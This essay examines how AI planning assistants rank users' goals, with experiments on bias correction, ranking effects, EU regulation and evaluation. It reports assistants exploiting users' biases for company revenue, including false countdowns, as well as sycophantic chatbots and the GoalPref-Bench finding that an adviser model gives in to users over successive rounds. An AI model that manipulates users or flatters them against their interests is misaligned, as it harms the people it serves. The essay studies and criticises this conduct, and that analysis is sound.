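- **Decoy effect:** People chose between an online magazine subscription for $59 and a print-and-online bundle for $125. Half also saw a decoy, print alone for $125, which is plainly worse than the bundle.
- **Sunk costs:** People had booked a hotel room for a meeting and then heard about a better room that was free. Half had already paid $300 that they couldn't get back, and half had paid $30.
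- **Outcome bias:** A taxi driver took the route that makes 11% of drivers late instead of the one that makes 15% late. The passenger either caught the flight or missed it, and people chose a route for the next trip.
- **Anchoring:** People said whether daily births in the US were above or below a random number, either 100 or 50,000, and then estimated the true figure, which is about 9,900.

The table shows the size of each bias, so smaller numbers are better:

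| | No AI | Optional advice | Compulsory advice | Compulsory reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy: fall in the share choosing the cheap subscription | 10 points | 18 points | 30 points | 17 points |
| Sunk costs: rise in the share keeping the hotel after paying $300 | 29 points | 23 points | 16 points | 24 points |
| Outcome bias: rise in the share choosing the worse route after a missed flight | 32 points | 26 points | 10 points | 25 points |
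| Anchoring: shift in the median estimate | 24,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

Compulsory advice reduced three of the four biases, two of them by more than two thirds. Optional advice clearly helped only with anchoring. The reflective chatbot didn't significantly reduce any of the biases.

The decoy result shows how advice can go wrong. Without AI, the decoy didn't make the bundle more popular, so there was little bias to remove. When there was no decoy, Pip could describe the $125 price as a trick and steer people to the cheap subscription. When the decoy was present, Pip could identify it correctly, warn that it pushes people towards the bundle, and then recommend the bundle as the logical choice. Ruth's list could likewise come with a correct explanation of the bias and still be in the wrong order.

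Reflection did affect answers to a fifth question, about whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five. Without AI, the share who approved was about 71 points higher when the killing meant pulling a lever than when it meant pushing someone off a bridge. With the reflective chatbot, the gap was about 56 points. BIT suggests that the chatbot's questions made people think about what the two cases have in common. One experiment can't establish a rule, but this result is consistent with the case for correcting Ruth's time estimates and asking about her values.

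The study's main weakness is that many people dropped out. In the group without AI, 94% finished, compared with 70% of those given compulsory advice and 65% of those given the reflective chatbot. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, the dropouts could account for some of the results or even reverse them. Compulsory advice worked best among those who stayed, but it lengthened the survey from six minutes to nearly ten, and Ruth might switch off an assistant that takes too much of her time.

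BIT then took the chatbot away and gave everyone two new scenarios, one with a decoy (gym memberships) and one with a sunk cost (a ticket for a film with terrible reviews). The groups that had used Pip did no better than the group that hadn't. This is discouraging for the teaching format, although a few minutes with a chatbot is not much teaching. Ruth's Friday message might work better because it would draw on her own mornings and could recur for months, but the BIT experiments give no reason to count on that. If an assistant improves her decisions, it will probably have to keep helping for as long as she wants the improvement.

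### How a ranked list creates its own biases

The anchor in the BIT experiment was a random number, and Pip largely cancelled its effect. A ranked list can also act as an anchor. Milkman (2026), in *Do we overvalue the #1 ranking?*, interviews Rick Larrick, a management professor at Duke University, about experiments in which people chose among six unnamed Manhattan restaurants. They saw each restaurant's overall score and its scores for qualities such as food and service. When the researchers added each restaurant's rank next to its overall score, more people chose the top one, although the ranks added no new information.

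A "1" beside a task on a to-do list gives it weight that the underlying calculation may not support. When tasks have nearly equal incentive points, numbering them 1, 2 and 3 makes a near tie look like a clear order. An assistant could instead show these tasks as a group and let the person pick.

People also give more weight to what they see first. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries influenced people's ratings more when they came before user reviews than after them. The reviews had the same influence in either position. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), 289 people made numerical estimates after seeing an anchor either before or after the relevant information. On average, their estimates covered 51% of the distance from the anchor to the truth when the anchor came first and 68% when it came second. (The effect size given in the paper is smaller than these averages imply, so the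 exact difference is uncertain.)

These results support asking Ruth for her own order before showing her the assistant's. If she opens her phone at 8.55 and the application is already on top, she starts from that list when she decides what matters that day.

### Asking first, and what to ask

The system could ask the user to compare goals in pairs, such as "Grant or book chapter?", since each question is easy to understand. *Menu Design Meets Market Design* (Caspari, Hild and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes answers more reliable. In a laboratory, people made fifteen choices among bundles of tasks that they might really have to do. Some chose from a large menu and others through a series of two-way choices. The researchers then unexpectedly offered each person the chance to swap each chosen bundle for one they had rejected.

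People reversed roughly one choice in six. Breaking the menu into pairs didn't help, and it made people with lower ability reverse their choices more often while feeling more confident in them.

Ranking four goals by comparing every pair takes six questions. If each answer independently had a one-in-six chance of being reversed, all six would stay the same only about a third of the time. That rate comes from bundles of laboratory tasks, and Ruth probably knows her own goals better, but a few taps on a setup screen are not a firm record of her priorities.

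"How much of the application is left to write?" is a better question, because Ruth knows things about the answer that the assistant doesn't, and the answer can change the ranking. The reflective chatbot's instructions suggested much broader questions, such as "What feels like the most important part of this problem to you?" That may partly explain why it did so little to reduce the biases, since someone who doesn't know that applications tend to take longer than planned won't find out by thinking harder about what matters to them.

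### What "now or later?" implies

Many reminders have a snooze button, which offers "later" beside "now". *Save More Today or Tomorrow* (Reiff, Dai and colleagues, 2023) tested this choice on 5,196 employees of four American universities. Each employee received a postcard inviting them to put more into a retirement plan. One version offered only an immediate increase, while the other also offered the option of starting the increase two to six months later.

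When people were offered only the option to raise their contributions now, 7.5% did so immediately. When they could also choose to do it later, that share was 1.9 percentage points lower. The later option didn't significantly increase the number who eventually raised their contributions, and average savings over the study were 16.5% lower. In a separate survey, 74% of industry professionals had expected this kind of choice to increase saving.

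Reiff and colleagues explain the result by what the offer signals. Putting "now" and "later" side by side suggests that either will do. Offering "now", and then "later" only to those who refuse, suggests that sooner is better. In a follow-up experiment, 2,682 people imagined choosing among three workplace benefits:

| Offer | How urgent the recommendation seemed (1 to 7) | Benefits chosen now | Benefits chosen in total |
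|---|---|---|---|
| Now only | 4.88 | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| Now or later, together | 4.55 | 1.49 | 1.84 |
| Now, then later after a refusal | 5.22 | Not reported separately | 2.14 |

Perceived urgency did contribute, but it accounted for only about 0.009 of the 0.37 drop in benefits chosen immediately. A simpler explanation for most of the drop is that some people prefer to wait when they can.

A month before the grant deadline, the assistant could ask Ruth whether she can do an hour on the application today, and offer to book an hour on Thursday only if she says no. It shouldn't ask, "Would you like to start the application today or next week?" But copying the savings experiment has two problems. A pension contribution starts by itself on the chosen date, while Ruth still has to do the work on Thursday, when present bias will apply again. The method also relies partly on making the task seem urgent,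 and Ruth already overreacts to apparent urgency.

On the last morning, a snooze button would be misleading. If she uses it to delay until ten, she will finish at 5.30 and miss the deadline. The interface should at least show her this.

### Showing people where they contradict themselves

The assistant could also leave the order to Ruth and point out where it conflicts with what she says matters. Chao Zhang and Abe Davis of Cornell University built a tool for this and presented it at CHI 2026, a human–computer interaction conference. Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial que detecta contradicciones* (2026) gives the example of someone choosing a car. They say how much they care about price, reliability and fuel economy, then choose between pairs of cars that the tool selects. If their choices don't fit their stated weights, the tool flags the mismatch, and they can change the weights or add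 a factor they had left out. Someone who keeps choosing red cars might realise that colour matters to them.

Earlier tools prevented conflicts between a person's ranking and their weights by allowing only rankings that the weights could explain. According to *Interactive Explainable Ranking*, CHI 2026 map's review of Zhang and Davis's paper, their tool lets people edit the ranking, the criteria and the weights separately, and then shows the contradictions. An AI can suggest where an item belongs, but the person checks each placement.

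With invented numbers, Ruth might give 70% of the weight to progress in her research and 30% to not keeping other people waiting. Suppose she scores the application 10 and 0 on these criteria, and the report 0 and 6:

- Application: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7
- Report: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 6 = 1.8

If she then puts the report first, the tool can show her that this order makes sense only if "not keeping people waiting" has at least 63% of the weight. She may decide that this criterion doesn't deserve that much and move the application up. Tomas would see the same contradiction and realise that he had left out a criterion, "keeps my account open". The assistant doesn't need to know in advance which of them has a good reason, because each resolves the conflict in their own way.

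There is little evidence so far. The researchers compared the tool with a traditional one and say that their results, though statistically significant, aren't conclusive because there were so few participants. Four people used the tool to rank short films and said it helped them move from gut feelings to reasons. Four teaching assistants used it to rank ten student projects, and their scores agreed with each other and with the original grades. Agreement is a reasonable aim in grading, but Ruth's ranking can be consistent and still be based on an ambition she would drop on reflection. The tool also relies on choices between two options, and the experiment by Caspari and colleagues suggests that some contradictions will just be slips. It would be tedious to use every morning, so it is best suited to setting up or revising her goals.

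### Advisers that make different mistakes

Showing Ruth only part of her list also affects her choice, and assistants often do this. An agent that sends a single message about one task has narrowed the day to one option. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of an earlier mathematical model, the algorithm can only make sure that the best option is in the subset, and the person has the final say. If the grant isn't among the three things the assistant mentions, Ruth may not get a chance to choose it, even if her judgement is good.

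Narrowing the options can also help, sometimes more when the adviser doesn't share the person's preferences. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who is choosing among three routes, only the first of which is any good to her. Left alone, she picks it 90% of the time and mistakes the second route for the best one the other 10%. A map service that shares her true preferences shows her its top two routes, the first and second, so she still goes wrong 10% of the time. A service that, unlike her, prefers the third route to the second shows her the first and third, which she never confuses, so she always chooses correctly.

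On mornings with a deadline, Ruth starts her expense report 80% of the time. An assistant with a perfect model of her values might show her the application and the report as her top two goals, and she would keep choosing the report. An assistant that underrated expense reports might show the application and the book chapter instead, and she would do the application.

The model counts only what the person ends up with, so it ignores that Ruth never agreed to have the report left off her list. The same list would cost Tomas $700. Song and colleagues use the term "uplift" for systems that leave every kind of user better off than they would be alone, and a single list without the report fails that test for Ruth and Tomas.

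The assistant can use the idea without hiding anything. In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, the researcher Alex Moehring says that people fail to allow for the overlap between their own information and an AI's. If the assistant takes Ruth's six-hour estimate from her calendar and repeats it back to her, she may mistake it for a second opinion. Moehring suggests training AI to focus on information that the person isn't already using. For Ruth, that would be the record of her past applications. The assistant would still make mistakes, but it would be less likely to make the same ones as Ruth, and she could see both tasks.

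### When people follow too readily

All these formats assume that Ruth will speak up when the assistant is wrong. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people ranked some stocks, saw an AI's ranking and then ranked the stocks again. The further their first ranking was from the AI's, the more they tended to move towards it (a correlation of 0.40), partly because they had more room to move. But those who started further away didn't report feeling significantly more influenced than the others, so asking users whether they feel steered is a poor way to find out whether they are being steered.

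The wording may matter too. Gurney, Miller and Pynadath (2023), in *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices*, had 400 people search for the best setting of two dials, twice alone and twice with an AI helper that controlled one dial. Some trusted the helper too much and did worse as a result, particularly when the game presented their scores as losses to reduce instead of points to gain. "You will lose the grant if you do the report first" also presents the choice as a loss. The experiment didn't test advice worded this way, but "application first: done by 4.30" gives Ruth the same estimate with less pressure.

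One experiment on estimating house prices, reviewed in CHI 2026 map, found that prompting people to think critically made them less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, but also more likely to reject it when it was right. The prompts also took more mental effort. It would be reasonable to save them for mornings when a mistake would have serious consequences, and otherwise let the assistant choose the order of Ruth's eleven emails, provided she has agreed to that.

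*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots in practice, lists signs that a user has begun to hand over value judgements to the AI. The user may repeatedly ask "What should I do?" and carry out the answer without evaluating it, delegate decisions about relationships, careers or ethics, or be unable to proceed without the AI's input on decisions people should make themselves. Warning signs in the AI's behaviour include giving directions instead of helping the user think through the options. A ranked list of goals gives directions by design, and whether Ruth spends the year on grants or on a book is a career decision.

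Always following the ranking can be harmless in small matters. If Ruth does whatever is at the top of her list every morning for a month, the list may be very good, or she may have stopped reading the reasons. The assistant could find out which by sometimes listing her tasks alphabetically, with only their deadlines and how long each will probably take, and letting her decide where to start.

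## Preventing the system from exploiting the biases it models

Someone who does whatever a list ranks first, without reading the reasons, is easy to help but also easy to exploit. Ruth's assistant has estimated how strongly a near deadline influences her so that it can correct for this when it ranks her goals. A company could use the same estimate to sell her things.

Suppose the company offers a software upgrade that Ruth values at 1.39 units less than getting on with her work. Under the noisy choice model with β = 1, she accepts the offer 20% of the time. If the message adds "ends at noon", and deadlines affect her purchases as strongly as they affect her mornings, the urgency bonus of 2.77 raises the acceptance rate to 80%. At a profit of $10 per sale, the deadline raises the average profit per message from $2 to $8.

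An assistant that decides how to present the offer can pick the display d with the highest value of

P(accept | d) · X

where X is what an acceptance is worth. If X is the company's $10, the best display has a countdown. If X is Ruth's loss of 1.39, the best display has no deadline, and sending no message is better still. Everything the assistant knows about Ruth's bias is in P, which is the same in both cases.

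Exploiting a bias also takes less information than correcting it. The assistant has to determine whether Ruth's hurry is a mistake before it can correct her ranking, but it can exploit her just by finding that messages with a countdown sell more. A system that learns from responses could find this without anyone intending it to.

Businesses exploited people's biases long before AI assistants existed. Gulati, Lozano and colleagues (2022), in *BIASeD*, give casinos, addictive apps and advertising as examples, and argue for using the same knowledge of biases to help people. They also ask whether AI could learn to place decoys and whether it could learn to spot them.

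### How more use can mean less benefit

A company can exploit people without intending to. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that wants only to make its users happy but can measure only how long they stay. It compares the platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips. The guest may have loved the chips, or may wish the host would take the bowl away.

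In the model, a person with an impulsive side and a deliberate side looks through a stream of items, such as posts or videos. After each item, with probability p, the impulsive side wants another and the person continues without thinking. Otherwise the deliberate side decides whether to stay. It gets an average value of v from each item while it is still interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. For each item, the person also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

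A visit then has two phases. While the deliberate side is interested, the person sees 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the impulsive side keeps them there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, which cost W each and bring nothing. Adding the phases gives

benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p)

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The second phase lengthens the visit and reduces the benefit. If the benefit would be negative, the deliberate side doesn't open the app.

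With invented values of W = 1, v = 1.4 and q = 0.8, this is what happens as the platform makes its items more compelling to the impulsive side:

| p | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 5.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.66 | 6.94 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | None, because the person stops visiting | 0 |

Before the last row, every change lengthens visits without reducing their number, so a team that judges by usage would approve each one. In the last row, the person abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only p changes, the setting with the most use always gives the user exactly zero benefit.

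Better items would also have lengthened visits. If the team had raised q to 0.833 and v to 1.433, the person would have seen six items per visit on average and gained 2.6. The person gains only 1 from visits at p = 0.5, which also average six items, so session length doesn't distinguish the two cases.

Minimising use could also reduce the benefit, because compelling items may be more enjoyable. If v = 1.4 + 0.8p, the benefit rises from 2 to 3 at p = 0.5, then falls to zero at about p = 0.84, when visits average 10.4 items. Making an assistant's reminders harder to ignore may likewise improve them up to a point.

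This is theory, and it doesn't show how often real products are on the harmful part of the curve. It also treats a person's deliberate side as their real self, which Infante and colleagues would dispute.

The model assumes that the person decides whether to open the app, which gives her some protection. An assistant that starts the interaction by sending unprompted messages removes much of that protection. Ruth can still mute or drop it, but she would lose the useful messages too. Suppose it finds her $100 a month in unbilled work and forgotten refunds. She has reason to keep it until its other messages cost her about $100 a month in lost time and needless purchases. A system tuned to get responses could therefore cancel out nearly all of its value to her while she kept using it regularly.

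### Impulses learned as goals

In *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023), the same three researchers, with Sunstein and others, argue more generally that designers wrongly treat what people do as evidence of what they would prefer on reflection. They describe three ways this inference fails.

People often act from habit or follow whatever the situation makes easy. Most smokers want to quit, but their purchases show a preference for cigarettes. People save more for retirement when the money comes out of future raises than when it reduces their present income. An algorithm trained on people saving from future raises would infer that people like saving, and one trained on people saving from present income would infer that they don't.

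People also have conflicting desires, and algorithms observe people at the moment of choice, when they tend to pick the immediately rewarding option. Netflix users fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream the lowbrow ones Netflix recommends. Similarly, Ruth does the expense report instead of following her Sunday plan.

Finally, recommendation systems need many observations, so they favour what is already popular. Without a lot of engineering, they would recommend Harry Potter to someone reading *Mastering the Art of French Cooking*. An assistant that filled the gaps in Ruth's record with other people's behaviour might similarly favour common goals, such as an empty inbox, over unusual ones.

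Their remedies vary in how well they suit an assistant:

- **Compare quick and deliberate behaviour.** One audit found more bias against outsiders in a Facebook algorithm trained on what people read in their feeds than in one trained on whom they befriended. A developer could similarly compare a ranking learned from Ruth's replies to notifications with one learned from her Sunday planning.
- **Run experiments on use.** People whom researchers paid to leave Facebook for four weeks used it 22% less afterwards and reported greater well-being, which suggests that some of their use had been habit.
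- **Measure over a longer period.** Morewedge's article *Why Algorithm-Generated Recommendations Fall Short* (2024), on Insights@Questrom, a Boston University site, reports that Facebook visits fell when Meta cut notifications to the most relevant ones, then recovered and grew. This should reassure companies that fewer messages need not cost them users. But visits are still a usage measure, so the growth doesn't show that users were better off.
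- **Learn from people who choose well.** Training self-driving cars on safe drivers makes sense because everyone agrees on what safe driving is. For goals, a developer would have to decide whose life is well ordered.
- **Add stated preferences.** Morewedge and colleagues recommend mixing these with behaviour, because people often can't explain their own preferences.

### What pulls an assistant's ranking away from its user

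An assistant that can make purchases gives its provider a more direct reason to exploit people. The main incentives should leave different traces:

| What the company gains from | Likely effect on Ruth's list | Signs in logs or design documents |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to messages | Quick tasks with deadlines crowd out the application | Reply rate or daily use is the only target, and messages increase while her main goals stand still |
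| Payment for proposing purchases | Offers displace tasks worth more to her | The ranking formula includes revenue, or paying merchants appear more often than equally good ones that don't pay |
| Sales of its own products | Its own services come up even when others are better | The log of options considered leaves out competitors |
| Renewed subscriptions | Small, visible successes come before slow, important work | Messages about money saved cluster just before the renewal date |

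No published audit of a named assistant appears to have looked for these signs. Some of the signs have innocent explanations. For example, an assistant might recommend its maker's calendar because it works best with that calendar.

A message that gives a deadline not found in the email or offer behind it would be stronger evidence. Timing could also be evidence, for example if purchase suggestions, unlike other messages, arrive mostly late in the evening or after bad news. The strongest evidence would be that the assistant corrects for Ruth's bias only when the company has nothing to gain from it. If it plays down the noon deadline on her expense report but puts a countdown on a paid offer, a poor estimate of her bias can't explain the difference.

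An auditor could also recompute old rankings with all payments set to zero and see whether the order changes. The auditor would need a record of what the assistant considered and dropped, and the companies don't mention one when they describe their current records.

To prevent exploitation, a designer has to restrict the purposes for which the system uses a person's bias, because banning a technique can also block helpful uses. A ban on using deadlines to influence Ruth, for example, would rule out asking a colleague to read her draft at eleven, which helps her finish the application because she is drawn to tasks with deadlines. Instead, the part of the assistant that proposes purchases could have no access to the estimate of her bias, and the part that ranks her goals could log which goal each use of the estimate served. The assistant should also tell her when it has created a deadline.

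Separating the parts isn't enough if the purchasing part learns from her responses, because it can rediscover the same weakness from sales data. The developer would also have to stop it from choosing the wording and timing of offers based on how often she accepts them.

### What the EU AI Act forbids

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities that come from age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 5*. Both require actual or likely "significant harm", as the compliance company Modulos notes. The ban on manipulation applies even when nobody intends to manipulate, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the think tank Future of Privacy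 Forum.

The threshold for harm excludes many cases. A false deadline that cost Ruth her grant might meet it, but one that got her to buy a $30 upgrade probably wouldn't. The listed vulnerabilities also don't include ordinary present bias or the pull of deadlines. The second ban might protect Ruth if an assistant pushed an expensive loan on her because it knew she couldn't pay a bill.

The third ban covers AI that infers emotions in workplaces and schools. Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act* (2024) lists an exception for medical or safety reasons. SAIG, a site about the Act, describes the ban as covering inference from biometric data. On that reading, Ruth's university couldn't give her an assistant that judges her mood from her voice, but the ban wouldn't cover one that noticed a rejection email and her reply to it. It also wouldn't cover an assistant that read her mood at home, outside work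 and education.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, but it isn't law. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

Article 10 would ban websites and apps whose design is likely to trick or manipulate consumers, or otherwise significantly skew their economic choices. Unlike the AI Act's ban, it would not require significant harm. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an annex would list ten manipulative designs that are always illegal, including false claims of low stock and nagging pop-ups. These rules would make the false countdown on the $30 upgrade much easier to challenge.

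Two definitions in the proposal would also help. It treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision" and recognises that circumstances can make people vulnerable (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). The wording requires a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair judgement. The death of a parent presumably qualifies, but a rejected grant application may not.

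*Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), from the Irish law firm William Fry, explains how the rules on buying agents would handle conflicts of interest. On first use, people would choose whether to confirm all, some or none of the contracts the agent proposes. If the provider is paid for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever the person chose. An agent funded by subscriptions could therefore buy things on its own, while one funded by commissions would have to keep asking.

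CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* reports that, according to the law firm Bristows, it is unclear whether a commission paid only after a sale counts as payment "for proposing" a contract. The rule also leaves a gap for ranking, because if a paid offer replaces a reminder about the grant, Ruth learns that someone paid for the offer but not what it replaced.

Under the EU proposal, providers would have to offer an off switch for features that encourage compulsive use, including persistent prompts to keep talking to a chatbot. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that this still leaves too much responsibility with users. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the opt-out a "historic mistake", according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*.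 The criticism is especially strong where present bias is the problem, because changing a setting takes a little effort now and the benefit comes later.

The proposal would also let courts and authorities order companies to disclose how they design and operate an online practice, subject to protection for trade secrets. Investigators could then get the design documents they would need to look for signs of a skewed ranking.

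### Steering people for their own good

These rules are mostly about deception, harm and money, so they barely cover an assistant that rearranges Ruth's list to help her. Under the AI Act, good intentions are no defence if a banned technique causes significant harm. But it is unclear whether silently moving the grant application to the top counts as a manipulative technique, and the ban doesn't apply if the move does her no harm. The Digital Fairness Act concerns people's behaviour as consumers, and Ruth isn't buying anything when she chooses between an expense report and a grant application.

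Rules meant for sellers could also restrict a helpful assistant. Asking "are you sure?" each time Ruth opens the report closely resembles nagging, and she might have a right to turn off such persistent prompts. That right protects her if the assistant is wrong about her, but if it is right, she may turn the prompts off on the very mornings she wanted them for. Neither law settles whether her choice on Sunday or her choice at nine should count.

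The consumer rules also don't deal with an assistant that serves an employer. Suppose Ruth's university provides the assistant and wants expense reports in on time. The university could put the report first every morning without being paid or selling her anything, and Ruth would be using the assistant as an employee rather than a consumer. At a minimum, the university should show her which items are on her list because of its priorities, and let her rank her own goals separately.

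## Testing whether the ranking serves the user

Ruth's university and the company that makes her assistant can both count how often she does what the list puts first, and ask how satisfied she is with it. A ranking that copies her bias would score well on both measures. On mornings with a deadline, Ruth picks the expense report 80% of the time without help, so a list with the report on top would match her choice that often even if it had no influence on her, while a list with the application on top would match it only 20% of the time unless it changed her mind. She would probably also rate the list with the report on top highly at lunchtime, when she has filed the report and the grant deadline is still hours away.

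### Following advice and benefiting from it

Developers face the same problem when they train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that this method works when people can judge an answer at once, as they can with working code. Advice about someone's life may take weeks to show its effects, and by then developers are no longer collecting ratings.

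People also seem to reward agreement when they judge answers immediately. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) describes a study in *Science* in which chatbots tended to side with users on personal matters, even when the users described harmful or illegal behaviour. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared advice from language models with top-voted advice on Reddit. GPT-4o beat the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, so a developer who went by the overall ratings would have preferred the more flattering model.

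Ratings can also rise for reasons unrelated to the quality of a ranking. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people asked a language model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. For one group, the model had no information about the person. For another, it had summaries of their earlier conversations, and for the third, it had a profile drawn from a survey. All three groups found the model more useful and more competent over time. If Ruth's satisfaction with her assistant rises during its first month, she may just be getting used to it.

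Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, assigned 2,302 people in Britain to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice. They rated its benefit about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who had ignored it.

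This doesn't look like a success when compared with the control group. Of the people in that group, who had talked about hobbies, 59.5% also said they had followed some advice, and they gave it the same one-point advantage. Well-being at follow-up didn't differ between the groups. People also followed advice on serious matters in more than 60% of cases, so a high acceptance rate doesn't mean that users are checking the recommendations that matter most.

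The trial covered a single conversation, relied on self-reports, and measured general well-being, which is only a rough indicator of whether someone finished a task such as a grant application. A daily ranking could still help users, but its developer couldn't learn that from how often people follow it or how much they like it.

### Better measures

| Measure | How to collect it from Ruth | How it can mislead |
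|---|---|---|
| Later endorsement | Ask on a calm day whether she would want the same order again | The assistant may have changed what she values |
| Goals reached | Check whether she finished the work, weighted by the values she gave at the start | Easy goals add up faster than hard ones |
| Regret | Ask about mornings when she followed the list and mornings when she overrode it | A bad result makes a sensible choice look foolish |
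| Corrections defeated | Count how often she gives a reason that reverses the correction | She may be too busy to reply, or invent a reason |

Luck can distort both the count of goals reached and the regret a user reports, so the developer should count whether Ruth submitted the application on time, not whether she won the grant, and ask her about regret before the funder replies.

The share of corrections that people defeat is the most direct evidence of false corrections. If the assistant moves the application to the top and Tomas replies that his project account will freeze at noon, he has supplied a fact that reverses the ranking. The developer should decide in advance which replies count as defeating a correction. If Tomas says "I'd just rather do the report," the assistant should also restore his order, because the decision is his. But the developer should count that reply separately,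 since it doesn't show that the assistant had its facts wrong.

### How a good detector can usually be wrong

Suppose an assistant has a detector for mistaken urgent-first choices. It flags 80% of the choices that are mistakes and 30% of those that are justified. How often a flag is wrong depends on how often the person makes mistakes:

| Mistakes per 100 urgent-first choices | Mistakes flagged | Justified choices flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
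|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 48 | 12 | 20% |
| 29 | 23 | 21 | 48% |
| 20 | 16 | 24 | 60% |

The detector is the same in every row, but its flags are right four times out of five for someone who often rushes without reason and only two times out of five for someone who rarely does. The 29 in the middle row is the earlier rough estimate based on the chocolate experiment. At that rate, nearly half of the flags would be false.

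Given Ruth's stakes, correcting her was better than asking her if the chance of a mistake was above about 43%. A flag in the top row means an 80% chance of a mistake, which justifies a correction, but in the bottom row it means a 40% chance, so the assistant should ask.

A detector that works well in the laboratory may therefore do badly in use, particularly if the developer tested it on equal numbers of mistaken and justified choices. Its flags can also become less accurate as the assistant helps the user. If the assistant's planning reduces Ruth's mistakes from 60 in 100 to 20, more of the same detector's flags will be wrong, and they will start to annoy her. When mistakes are rare, reducing false flags helps more than catching every mistake. In the bottom row, 55% of the flags would still be wrong if the detector caught all 20 mistakes. If it instead flagged 10% of justified choices rather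 than 30%, 33% of its flags would be wrong.

The developer has to estimate the rate of mistakes for each person, and a few weeks of data won't give a precise estimate. If Ruth gives a good reason for rejecting 8 of 20 corrections, the true share could be from about 22% to 61%. The assistant should also ask about a random sample of mornings it didn't flag, since it would miss 12 mistakes in the top row.

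### GoalPref-Bench

Developers can test some behaviour before anyone uses the assistant, such as whether it keeps to a person's long-term goal when the person argues for something easier. Kelley and Riedl (2026) built the GoalPref-Bench benchmark for this in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. GPT-4o wrote its 250 scenarios from short descriptions of a conflict, such as wanting reasons to buy something while needing to keep to a budget. Each scenario contains a long-term goal, an immediate preference that conflicts with it, and facts the person doesn't know, such as the real cost. It also lists reasons for the adviser to be honest and reasons to please the person.

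In the test, two copies of the model Qwen3 235B talk for ten rounds. One is the adviser and has the facts, and the other plays a person who dismisses difficulties and asks for shortcuts. After each round, another model judges whether the adviser has moved from its opening position towards the person's immediate preference. A gentler tone doesn't count as moving, but agreeing that the person can have both does.

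The odds that the adviser gave in rose by a factor of about 1.4 with each further round. At that rate, an adviser with a 5% chance of giving in during the first round would have about a 55% chance by the tenth.

Kelley and Riedl also varied how personal the conversation was. Giving the adviser a profile of the person, including their age, education and personality, made no detectable difference. But when the simulated person argued from their own experiences, relationships and feelings, the odds that the adviser gave in were about 4.6 times as high.

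They report this goal test for only one model, so it doesn't show which models do it best. In other tests, they gave nine models a user's profile. On personal advice questions, the profile made answers more emotionally supportive but also more likely to challenge how the person had framed the problem. In debates, it made models more open to the user's opinion. An assistant that knows Ruth well could therefore become better at questioning her plans or easier to persuade, depending on how it understands its role.

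GoalPref-Bench can't measure false corrections, because the adviser in its scenarios is always right. "My project account will freeze at noon" is a personal argument for doing the urgent task, and an assistant should accept it. A model that never accepted such arguments would get a perfect score on the benchmark and would override Tomas every time. A version for ranking goals would need scenarios in which the person has a good reason that the adviser doesn't know, and separate scores for changing the advice too easily and sticking to it too long.

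### An opt-in mode for long-term well-being

Anderson and colleagues propose that providers offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks the problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them. The coach would have to explain its objections briefly, and the user could overrule it. Providers would judge the mode by users' regret, their progress towards goals, and follow-up questions days or weeks later.

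They suggest several training signals. The easiest is to score single replies for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as keeping emotional support separate from agreement. A harder one is a model that predicts how a conversation will turn out. The hardest is to compare whole conversations by what happened to people afterwards. For spreading a delayed reward over earlier steps, they point to the theorem that also underlies incentive points, but it doesn't show which outcomes are worth rewarding.

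Anderson and colleagues answer four objections. Some think training on immediate preferences is the right default because it produces agreeable, widely usable systems. The proposal leaves that default in place, which seems a sufficient reply. Others would change only the product's interface and instructions. Anderson and colleagues expect a model trained for approval to work against such changes. GoalPref-Bench gives some support for this, since the Qwen3 adviser was instructed to serve the long-term goal and still drifted from it.

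Another objection is that long-term outcomes are too noisy to measure and too private to collect. Proponents of measuring them accept the difficulty and ask for voluntary, minimal follow-ups. This protects privacy but makes the noise worse, because few people may answer, and those who do may have unusually strong feelings.

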